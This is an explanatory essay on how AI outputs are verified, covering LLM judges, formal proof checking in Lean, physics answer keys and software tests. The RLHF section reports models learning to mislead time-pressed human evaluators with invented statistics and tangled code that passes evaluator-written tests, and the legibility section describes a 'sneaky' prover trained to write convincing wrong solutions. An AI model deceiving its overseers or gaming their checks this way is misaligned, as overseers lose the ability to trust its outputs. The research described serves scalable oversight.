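Zhou and colleagues measured a similar effect directly by discarding the answers a checker rejected and measuring the accuracy of the rest. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, with GPT-4o as the checker, the accuracy gap between the 9-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. The smaller model's errors were easier to filter out. For strong solvers, filtering raised accuracy by at most 10 points. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter checker with GPT-4o made little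 difference for these solvers, because both checkers missed most of the errors.

A checking method that works well on a weak model's mistakes may work badly on a strong model's, even when the problems are identical. This could make it harder to oversee systems more capable than the overseer.

### Does a checker have to be able to solve the problem?

If checkers often work by solving the problem first, a checker that can't solve it should struggle to judge an answer. Across all their problems, Zhou and colleagues found that better solvers were better checkers, and the relationship was nearly linear. It broke down on hard problems and on the easiest ones. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and models that solved more of the problems were only slightly better at checking answers. In one group of hard problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B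 about 40%, yet they checked about equally well. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy differed by about 10 points. Being able to solve a problem evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will notice a mistake in someone else's answer.

On hard multiple-choice reasoning problems, some checkers did worse than a coin toss. Zhou and colleagues explain how this can happen when a checker picks a wrong option and rejects every answer that differs from its own. It rejects all the correct answers and accepts a wrong answer whenever the solver chose the same wrong option. If the question has three options, the solver's wrong answers match the checker's about half the time. The checker's true positive rate is then zero and its true negative rate 50%, for a balanced accuracy of 25%. With ten options, as in the knowledge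 questions, wrong answers would match less often, so the same checker would reject about eight wrong answers in nine and have a balanced accuracy of 44%.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested the link between solving and checking more directly by giving checkers the answer. They hired finance professionals to write 160 questions with full solutions, such as how to record a two-year telephone lease in a company's accounts. Each question and solution took about an hour to write and verify. They also added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, with reference answers written by GPT-4. They reviewed these references and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning, so they rewrote them.

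Six models then answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked each of the 1,200 answers three times. They marked an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the models also served as judges. Each judge worked under several conditions: with no reference answer, with one it had written itself, and with one written by a human expert.

Krumdick and colleagues report agreement between judge and expert as Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. If a judge and an expert agree on 80% of answers, and chance alone would have them agree on 50%, kappa is (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o had the following scores when picking the correct answer from a pair.

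| | No reference | Its own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged answers well on questions it could answer itself and poorly on the rest. Using its own answer as the reference made its judgments worse on the questions it couldn't answer, presumably because it then compared the candidates with a wrong solution. A human reference removed most of the difference between the two sets of questions. The pattern was similar when GPT-4o judged one answer at a time. On the questions it had got wrong, kappa rose from 0.16 without a reference to 0.81 with a human one. Given a human reference, even a 7-billion-parameter model could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

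The last column shows that GPT-4o judged the same candidate answers to the same questions well once it had a correct solution to compare them with. This suggests that its trouble judging questions it gets wrong is connected to its own answers, and is not simply a result of those questions being harder for any judge. An incorrect reference, however, was worse than none. On a set of questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across all five judges was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with a human one, 0.61 with one that GPT-4o had written and people had confirmed, and 0.21 with one that had deliberate errors in it.

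The human annotators also had the expert solutions when they marked, which weakens the design. Some of the extra agreement may come from judge and annotator following the same document, including on borderline answers. That could inflate the figures for human references, but it doesn't explain why unaided judges did so much worse on questions they couldn't answer.

### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

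Many people who couldn't name the capital of Australia would recognise it in a list. Language models show the same asymmetry. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied it using 150 invented facts, such as a cure for a disease that doesn't exist, to be sure that no model had already been trained on them. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact and tested them after every pass through the training text. In one test, the model had to give the answer ("What is the cure for this disease?"). In the others, it had to accept a correct answer or reject a wrong one.

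All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could tell right answers from wrong ones well above chance but could hardly ever supply the right one. The gap usually closed with more training, but it reopened when Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated material, because the models lost the ability to produce the facts faster than the ability to recognise them.

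Models with this kind of knowledge can be useful checkers. In one test, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of correct scores put to it and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose two friends disagree about a score, and one of them is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 about both claims, it will accept only the right one 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time (0.20 × 0.12). In the remaining cases it will accept both claims or neither, so the friends will know that the check was inconclusive.

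Comparing the 50% with the 80% and 88% somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, while a guess at a basketball score is almost never right. Davidson and colleagues account for this by measuring how much better verification does than guessing.

A wrong answer is also harder to recognize if it was true at some other time. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. Nothing in the new text indicated that the old answer was now false. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3, both already in public use, showed a milder version of the problem. When asked whether a song held a certain place in the American music charts in a given week, they were worse at rejecting the song that had held that place a week earlier or later than at rejecting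 a random song from the top ten.

A checker may not even need to know more than the solver. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and a second model read the answer without writing anything. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, so the second model's surprise at the answer is easy to calculate. Their main measure is

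surprise = exp(−average of log p),

where p is the probability that the second model gave to each piece of text in the answer. If the answer is a single word to which the second model gave a 50% chance, the surprise is 2. If it gave the word a 2% chance, the surprise is 50. When the first model confidently claims that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, its own confidence gives no warning, but a second model that expected 1941 will score the answer as surprising.

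Gorbett and Jana scored this signal by the chance that a random wrong answer is more surprising to the second model than a random right one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On a broad multiple-choice test, the second model's surprise averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The surprise score had no detectable correlation (0.11) with how much better the second model was at the test, but there were too few pairs of models to rule out a modest one. Gorbett and Jana conclude that two models of similar ability can check each other if they come from different families, because their knowledge tends to differ.

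Surprise was much less useful on problems that take several steps. In one pairing on grade-school mathematics, the second model could solve 90% of the problems itself and the first only 37%, yet the signal scored just 0.65. The second model could have caught most of the first model's errors by working out the answers, but it didn't use that ability when it only read them. These models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the signal would work on the strongest systems.

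These findings are consistent with those of Krumdick and colleagues if we account for the kind of question. A checker can recognise a date or a name on sight if it has stored enough about it. The result of a long accounting calculation looks much like any other figure, so the checker has to redo the calculation unless somebody supplies the correct result. A checker can confirm the factors of a number by multiplying them. So a checker needs to be able to solve the problem only when it has no other way to judge the answer, which seems to have been the case for the models without a reference on the finance questions.

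### Does longer reasoning help?

Most of the checkers in these experiments reasoned fairly briefly before giving a verdict, and many of them are now old. Newer models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Zhou and colleagues repeated their main tests with two such versions of Qwen3. Like the ordinary checkers, these models accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems and caught fewer errors from stronger solvers. But they also got better at detecting wrong answers as problems got easier, while the ordinary checkers had shown no trend. Longer reasoning apparently lets a checker use its ability to solve an easy problem to spot mistakes in answers to it, which Qwen2.5-72B failed to do with Paul and Jesse.

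Davidson and colleagues varied how much GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 reasoned before answering, and found that this didn't meaningfully change how often the models produced the right fact or how well they verified facts overall. More reasoning did make OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. The lack of improvement is understandable, since thinking for longer can't recover a fact the model never stored, such as a basketball score.

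### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Training can also change how hard a model's answers are to check. A model rewarded when judges approve its answers may learn to give the kinds of wrong answers they accept.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.) In their first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word-pieces, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to decide within three minutes which answer was correct. Reading the passage at an ordinary pace would take longer than that. In the second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program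 was correct, and could write tests and run them.

Feedback training raised people's approval rate for the model's answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the source of the reward, but the share of answers that were correct barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people were much more likely to approve the wrong answer after training.

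| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward model built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading questions, general reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The programmers' true negative rate therefore fell from 70% to 52%, although they spent slightly longer on each program than before. In the first row, people's overall error rate rose to 58.5% when they saw the model's argument, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

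Wen and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after training. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers were often easy to recognise as wrong, for instance because it defended option A and then concluded in favour of B. After training, it argued consistently for one side and supported it with invented statistics or selected quotations. Its programs became more tangled and had fewer clearly separated parts, so the students relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the later program passed only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, against 58% for the earlier one, but it passed every test that the human evaluator wrote.

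Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code from Wen and colleagues' study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and reported major bugs. They think the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit, and may account for much of what the study found. When they corrected the setup for one of the experiments, the evidence for the original claims did not reappear. In a longer post about the review, they describe their own evidence as partial but argue that the bugs alone are enough to put the conclusions in doubt. They add in a summary on the forum LessWrong that they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

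The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to the effects of ordinary feedback training. They may still be useful evidence about human checkers, because the bugs that Chandna and colleagues describe are in the training. Whatever produced the later answers, people working under time pressure accepted more of the wrong ones. The reward for programming was also easy to exploit by design. Wen and colleagues gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators had written only two or three simple tests per program in a trial run, so a model gained nothing by passing harder tests.

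Zhou and colleagues found in experiments with 15 models that stronger models make mistakes that are less obvious, but the models differ in size, training text and method all at once, so the experiments don't settle whether feedback training makes errors harder to catch. A better comparison would vary only the reward used to train one model. Wen and colleagues made one such comparison by training a model on whether its answers were actually correct. When that model was wrong, it misled people far less often than the models trained on imitations of human judgment, but this result depends on a training setup that is now disputed.

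### When training makes answers easier to check

Developers can also try to make answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call a solution legible if its reasoning is clear and easy to check. At OpenAI, they first trained a model on grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers and not for explaining them. The model became accurate, but its solutions no longer resembled the ones people write, and people with limited time had trouble judging them.

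Their remedy is a game between a large model, the prover, and a smaller one, the verifier. The prover plays two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the sneaky role it tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Training goes in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to predict which solutions are correct, from a balanced mixture of the solutions that provers wrote in earlier rounds.
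2. The prover learns to do better in both roles against the new verifier.

The prover earns more for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among those that fit, it earns more for the ones the verifier finds more convincing. In the helpful role, a persuasive wrong solution therefore always earns less than a clumsy correct one. Without that rule, training could reward the helpful prover for persuasive wrong solutions, as training on approval alone can.

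Kirchner and colleagues adapt the two conditions of an interactive proof, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and always accepted, and soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Soundness is much stricter than a high true negative rate on ordinary mistakes, because it also covers mistakes designed to get past this particular verifier. The researchers prove that, if the prover could be any function from problems to solutions, finding a suitable equilibrium of the game would be equivalent to meeting both conditions perfectly. Real language models don't satisfy that assumption, and training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium, so in practice the researchers look for high rates instead of perfect ones.

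Over the rounds of training, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover solved more problems. More surprisingly, although Kirchner and colleagues had trained the prover to be legible to a small model, human judges with limited time also became more accurate at marking the helpful prover's solutions. They became less accurate at marking the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws had grown subtler. Solutions that confused the small verifier tended to confuse people too, which is useful for oversight because it suggests developers could use a small model in place of people for much of this training.

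Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover ended up more accurate than the model they started with, but less accurate than the one they had trained for correctness alone. They call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". A developer who cares only about scores has a reason to avoid it, but one who needs to know which answers to trust may find it acceptable.

The game also produces a model that is good at writing wrong solutions that people accept. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same network given different instructions, so a developer who released it would have to be sure that nobody could switch it to the sneaky role. Used carefully, the sneaky role is somewhat useful as a source of realistic errors for testing overseers. These errors would make a harder test than a weak model's mistakes, and experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that the difference could be large. Models that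 point out bugs in code, for example, need to catch the kind of bugs a strong programmer would leave behind.

The human judges could have solved the grade-school problems themselves with a little more time, so legible reasoning only had to save them effort. On problems beyond the judges' ability, it would have to make up for knowledge they lack. The game also requires the correct answer to every training problem, both to train the verifier and to determine whether the prover has fulfilled its role. Kirchner and colleagues leave training without those answers to future work. One possibility is to train the verifier on easy problems and hope that its judgment carries over to harder ones.

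## How do the two come apart in mathematics?

Kirchner and colleagues could mark their training problems automatically because the answers were already known. Mathematicians working on open problems have no known answers to compare against, but they can check results in other ways, which differ in how much effort they take and which errors they miss. Suppose a country has only 5-cent and 8-cent coins. What is the largest amount that nobody can pay exactly?

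The answer is 27 cents. A grader with an answer key can mark a solution in a second by looking at its last line, but this check doesn't distinguish someone who proved the answer from someone who tried every amount up to 40, saw that 27 was the last failure, and stopped.

If a solver answers 28 instead, anyone can refute it by paying 28 cents with four 5-cent coins and one 8-cent coin. This payment is a counterexample, an explicit object that disproves a general claim. Checking it takes one line of arithmetic, however long it took to find. But no single payment can prove that 27 cents is impossible to pay, just as no single route could prove that the travelling salesman has no short route.

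To settle the whole question, someone has to write a proof and someone else has to read it:

- Nobody can pay 27. With zero, one, two or three 8-cent coins, the remainder is 27, 19, 11 or 3 cents, and none of these is a multiple of 5.
- The next five amounts are all possible: 28 = 4×5 + 8, 29 = 5 + 3×8, 30 = 6×5, 31 = 3×5 + 2×8, and 32 = 4×8.
- Every larger amount is one of these five plus some number of 5-cent coins.

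Reading this proof takes about a minute, but the reader has to look for omissions as well as mistakes. If the proof had stopped at 31, every calculation in it would be right, but it would not cover 32, 37, 42 and so on. In a research paper, a gap like that can be somewhere in a hundred pages, and a referee may spend months checking the paper and still miss it.

The most thorough check is to write the proof in a formal language and have a computer test every step. This is more work for whoever writes the proof. The reader no longer has to follow the argument, but still has to confirm that the computer checked the right claim.

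### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where no researcher can personally verify every result. For the coin problem, the statement has two halves. One is that 5a + 8b is never 27 when a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The other is that for every n above 27, there are natural numbers a and b with 5a + 8b = n. The check then runs as follows:

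1. Lean looks up each term in the statement. Most definitions come from Mathlib, a large shared library that human experts have checked.
2. The user, who may be a person or an AI system, gives commands known as tactics. After each one, Lean displays what remains to be proved. For n = 29, the user supplies a = 1 and b = 3, and what remains is 5×1 + 8×3 = 29, which Lean settles by calculation.
3. For larger amounts, the user proves a general rule: if a and b pay n, then a + 1 and b pay n + 5. A tactic finds the algebra that justifies it.
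4. Lean converts the tactics into one long formal proof, in which every step names the rule it uses and the earlier facts it depends on.
5. A small program called the kernel goes through this proof. If a step uses the rule "if P, then Q", the kernel confirms that P has a proof before it accepts Q. At the end, it confirms that the result is exactly the original statement.

If the user forgot about 32, Lean would report an unproved case. The tactics don't have to be correct, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof they produce. Anyone who doubts the kernel can export the proof and check it with a separately written kernel.

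A proof can get around Lean's check in a few ways. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on noze's company blog, describes two. The command "sorry" lets a user leave a step unproved, which leaves a gap in everything that depends on that step. The tactic "native_decide" hands part of the work to Lean's compiler, so the reader has to trust much more code. Both are easy to find, since Lean can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem. A bug in the kernel would be more serious. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog run by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, notes that Lean has had one such bug and could well have more.

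Apart from such bugs, Lean's true negative rate is essentially 100%. Its true positive rate is very low on proofs as mathematicians normally write them, because it can't parse ordinary prose and rejects any step the author left to the reader.

### Checking what the theorem says

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In the second half of the coin problem, suppose the user had let a and b be integers instead of natural numbers. They could then be negative, which amounts to letting the shopkeeper give change. People could then pay any amount, because two 8-cent coins minus three 5-cent coins is one cent. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might believe it settled the original problem. The user could also leave out the first half of the statement. The rest would be true and correctly proved, but it wouldn't show that 27 is the largest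 impossible amount. noze calls such a theorem "true and off target".

Some mistakes in a formal statement are found when someone tries to prove it. Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The Lean version is false because it uses natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tries to prove it will fail. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof can succeed without anyone noticing the mistake.

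How long it takes to check a statement has little to do with how long its proof is. In October 2026, OpenAI released a 199-page paper by one of its models on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*), so an expert can read it in minutes.

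The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check in this way. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom has a Lean proof, but Mathlib doesn't yet define most of the sporadic groups, so the theorem's statement relies on a library written by AI. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader would have to understand, and reports having met no one who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

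Xena argues that the best evidence for this statement is that Axiom's system proved it. If a wrong definition had left one of the groups off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. This is a good argument, but it might not catch an error that added a superfluous entry to the list or made the definition of a simple group too narrow, because the claim that every simple group is on the list could still be true and provable.

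Errors in a shared library would also affect every later theorem that uses it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics. But they are deeply concerned by calls to do it as fast as possible, and think a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage.

### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, part of it done with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof reduced the problem to thousands of possible local arrangements, which computers then ruled out. It came to about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

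The *Annals of Mathematics* asked twelve referees to check Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After about four years, the head of the panel reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal's editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy, and the *Annals* published the proof in 2005 without full certification. The proof had been hard to find and was also very hard to check. Another four years of reading might not have helped, because people can't follow that much calculation by hand.

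In 2003 Hales started a project to write the whole proof in formal languages similar to Lean's. It took until 2014, and he and 21 co-authors published the result in 2017. One part of the computation alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. During the project, Hales and some of his colleagues published a list of errors in the original text, none of which invalidated the proof.

A mathematician who wants to know whether Kepler was right no longer has to read the 300 pages. The formal theorem concerns a packing, defined as a set of points that are at least 2 apart. The points are the centres of balls of radius 1. For every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

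number of points within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

This is Kepler's claim because a ball of radius r has r³ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so dividing the number of points by r³ gives roughly the share of the large ball that the small ones fill. The last term allows for balls near the edge. After the division it becomes c/r, which approaches zero as r grows. The reader also has to check the definitions. If the definition of a packing had required points to be at least 3 apart, the theorem would still be true, but it would follow from a simple comparison of volumes.

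Formalization has become much easier since then. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model has written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a well-known list of 100 theorems to formalize. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. Checking a formal proof can still require a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic's proof was 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory checking it. He succeeded on a machine that Anthropic lent him, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

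### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues put the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases.

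Finding these results was therefore cheap, at least for OpenAI. None of the problems had an answer key, so mathematicians had to use the other kinds of check.

For 78 of the problems, the result was a counterexample. Counterexamples can be quick to check, but not always. One of the 78 disproves Borsuk's conjecture in nine dimensions, according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release. The conjecture implies that any bounded nine-dimensional shape can be divided into ten pieces, each with a smaller diameter than the whole. Checking a counterexample therefore requires a proof or an exhaustive computation showing that no division of the shape into ten pieces works.

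Around 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of the 290 theorems that had any did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is an intermediate result, Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were finished. Counting every paper with Lean code as verified would be wrong for about one in eight of them, even if all the code were correct.

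OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that had needed repairs by October 10, which they consider normal for research mathematics. The share withdrawn, about 0.4%, is not an error rate, because nobody had yet read most of the others closely. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

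Reading the proofs has been slow. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, tried to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain optimization problems. She had spent much of her career trying to prove the conjecture, but she found the proof impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and the properties of one key construction were scattered through the text. She asked OpenAI's Astra model to state those properties, and it did so by combining claims from all over the proof.

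A Lean certificate shows that this proof is correct, so Moshkovitz read it only to understand why the conjecture is true. Readers of the manuscripts without Lean code also have to use the text to check whether the proof is correct. Kirchner and colleagues' model wrote similarly opaque solutions after being trained only for correctness.

Mathematicians have found ways to reduce the work of checking. Someone outside OpenAI has replicated the Lean check of the zeta function result. Fortnow asked Claude to rewrite the Unique Games paper more clearly, according to comments quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians. The same commentator expects that people will eventually read all the proofs, fix them where necessary and produce readable versions, and that they will also find some bugs in Lean. This will take time. In mid-November, Xena reported that many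 of the Lean files still needed basic checks, such as whether the statement matches the paper and whether the code compiles, though Xena had no reason to expect them to fail. The model had spent three hours on each result and left mathematicians with more than five weeks of checking.

### Right answers with wrong proofs

Before models could solve open problems, developers mostly tested them on competition mathematics and marked only the final answer. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), people judged the proofs that accompanied models' correct answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 reached the right answer about equally often, but only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. A developer who rewarded o3 for matching the answer key would have rewarded a faulty or incomplete argument about two times in five.

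These models are now old, and newer ones write much better proofs, but checking a final answer is still different from checking the proof behind it. A correct answer with a bad proof may be good enough for a user who only wants the number, but it isn't if later work will build on the argument.

People can't grade every proof by hand, so developers use models as graders. Like a solver, a grader can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models do very well when they only have to guess whether a proof is correct, but significantly worse when they have to justify the verdict in detail. One explanation is that a grader can often recognise a bad proof from its general appearance without finding the error. If so, its accuracy may fall as solvers improve, since Zhou and colleagues found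 that stronger solvers make fewer obvious mistakes.

Graders also disagree about harder problems. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) gave models 46 open problems in mathematics and 36 in physics, and had four evaluators judge the submissions. All four accepted a solution to ten problems, but at least one accepted a solution to 18. An overseer who accepted any single approval would count almost twice as many solved problems as one who required all four. Even the lower count could be wrong, because the evaluators might all miss the same error.

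Astra solved eight of the physics problems but only one of the mathematics problems, according to the language model Qwen, one of the evaluators. This doesn't mean that Astra is worse at mathematics. The benchmark was meant to contain problems whose solutions would be comparatively easy to check. In mathematics this led to famous old conjectures, which made that half harder to solve, whereas many of the physics problems only required extending a known construction.

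### When the answer key is wrong

Checking an answer against a key takes almost no effort, but the check is reliable only if the key is right. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished research calculations with answers that were easy to verify and hard to guess. They collected 50, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. One concerned a model of a black hole, and one of the original paper's authors took about a day to adapt it from the earlier calculation.

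Even a definite answer can be hard to mark, because physicists can write the same formula in many ways. Chandra and colleagues therefore asked for numerical answers. Where the natural answer was a formula, they gave values for its quantities and had the model calculate the result. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly when it could search the web. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two questions did not specify a convention, so the key had to accept more than one answer to each. Chandra and colleagues warn that other ambiguities may remain undetected.

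Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faulty grading in other physics tests too. They had physicists examine answers marked wrong on six existing tests, then repaired or removed faulty questions and corrected the marking. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had different scores after these corrections.

| Test | Original score | Corrected score |
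|---|---|---|
| PRISM-Physics | 13% | 95% |
| PHYBench | 27% | 90% |
| CritPt | 32% | 88% |
| HLE-Physics | 47% | 79% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61% | 87% |
| UGPhysics | 83% | 92% |

On the three tests drawn from public sources (PRISM-Physics, PHYBench and UGPhysics), the physicists blamed the model for only 4 of the 152 failures they examined. Some of the others had trivial causes. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the answer key gave √6P/18. These are equal, but the automatic grader compared how the formulas were written and gave no marks.

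The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. On four of the tests, the physicists reviewed only questions where every one of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been marked wrong. If the model had made the same mistake as the answer key, its wrong answer would have counted as correct, and the question would have stayed in the test without review.

Errors in an answer key matter more as solvers improve. Suppose a key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 problems, and a solver's wrong answers never happen to match it. A solver that gets half the problems right will disagree with the key about 525 times and be right in about 25 of those cases (5%). A solver that gets 98% right will disagree only about 69 times but be right in 49 of those cases (71%). A grader can therefore safely treat the weaker solver's mismatches as mistakes, but a mismatch from the stronger solver is more likely to be an error in the key.

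Someone then has to find out which it is, and this can require solving the problem again. Ansari and colleagues needed dozens of physicists, each working in their own specialty. The physicists had to derive the CritPt answers themselves because they could not see the official solutions.

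## How do the two come apart in software?

Programmers write software as source code, which a compiler turns into instructions for the machine. Compiling removes the comments, the names and much else that made the code readable. Decompilation means working backwards from the finished program to source code. Hobbyists decompile old video games so that they can modify them or run them on new devices. The administrator of decomp.dev, a website for such projects, says that rebuilding a moderately large game used to take several people years (quoted in Koebler, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, 2026).

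Checking the result takes almost no effort. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes the usual method, in which the hobbyist compiles the rebuilt code with the original compiler and settings, then compares the output with the original game byte by byte. If every byte matches, the two programs will do the same thing on every input, even untested ones. The comparison also works on a single function, a named piece of a program that does one job, so an AI agent can keep rewriting a function until it matches, without anyone grading its attempts.

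In October 2026, decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had made the work so easy that the community around it had broken down. Volunteers deserve credit alongside AI agents, since they had already spent five or six years on many of the games now in the headlines, according to TechSpot.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that started without an automatic comparison. For the first month, three AI agents rebuilt the code of a first-person shooter while a fourth reviewed their work. They got through about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded its maps. The code was very readable, but the agents had invented some of the game's logic and left out other parts. The reviewer could compare the code with the original game, but couldn't easily tell a mistake from an improvement because the project also aimed to modernise the code. It tended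 to accept whatever justification the other agents had written in their comments. Heumann concluded that the agents needed an automatic pass-or-fail check for each function. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that 83% of the rebuilt functions now match the original.

Some of the other 17% may be correct too, since a function can do the same job with slightly different instructions and fail the comparison. The comparison also ignores readability. Willison (2025), in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, quotes the hobbyist Chris Lewis, who thinks good rebuilt code should look like something a developer of the time would plausibly have written. Replacing every variable name with a random letter would make the code much harder to read but usually leave the bytes unchanged.

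For new software, there is no original to compare with, so programmers mostly rely on tests.

### A function that passes its tests

A test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a website allows usernames made of letters, digits and the symbols _ . @ + and -. A programmer writes this function in the language Python:

```python
def valid_username(name):
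    return re.match(r'^[\w.@+-]+$', name) is not None
```

The square brackets contain the allowed characters, where `\w` stands for letters, digits and the underscore. The plus sign after the brackets means "one or more of these", and `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the name. The programmer then writes five tests.

| Username | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| alice | accept | accept |
| bob.smith | accept | accept |
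| alice smith | reject | reject |
| alice! | reject | reject |
| (nothing) | reject | reject |

The function passes all five, but it is wrong. In Python, `$` matches at the end of the text and also just before a final line break, so the function accepts "alice" followed by a line break, even though line breaks are not allowed. Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, had this fault in its username check. Its developers fixed it by replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

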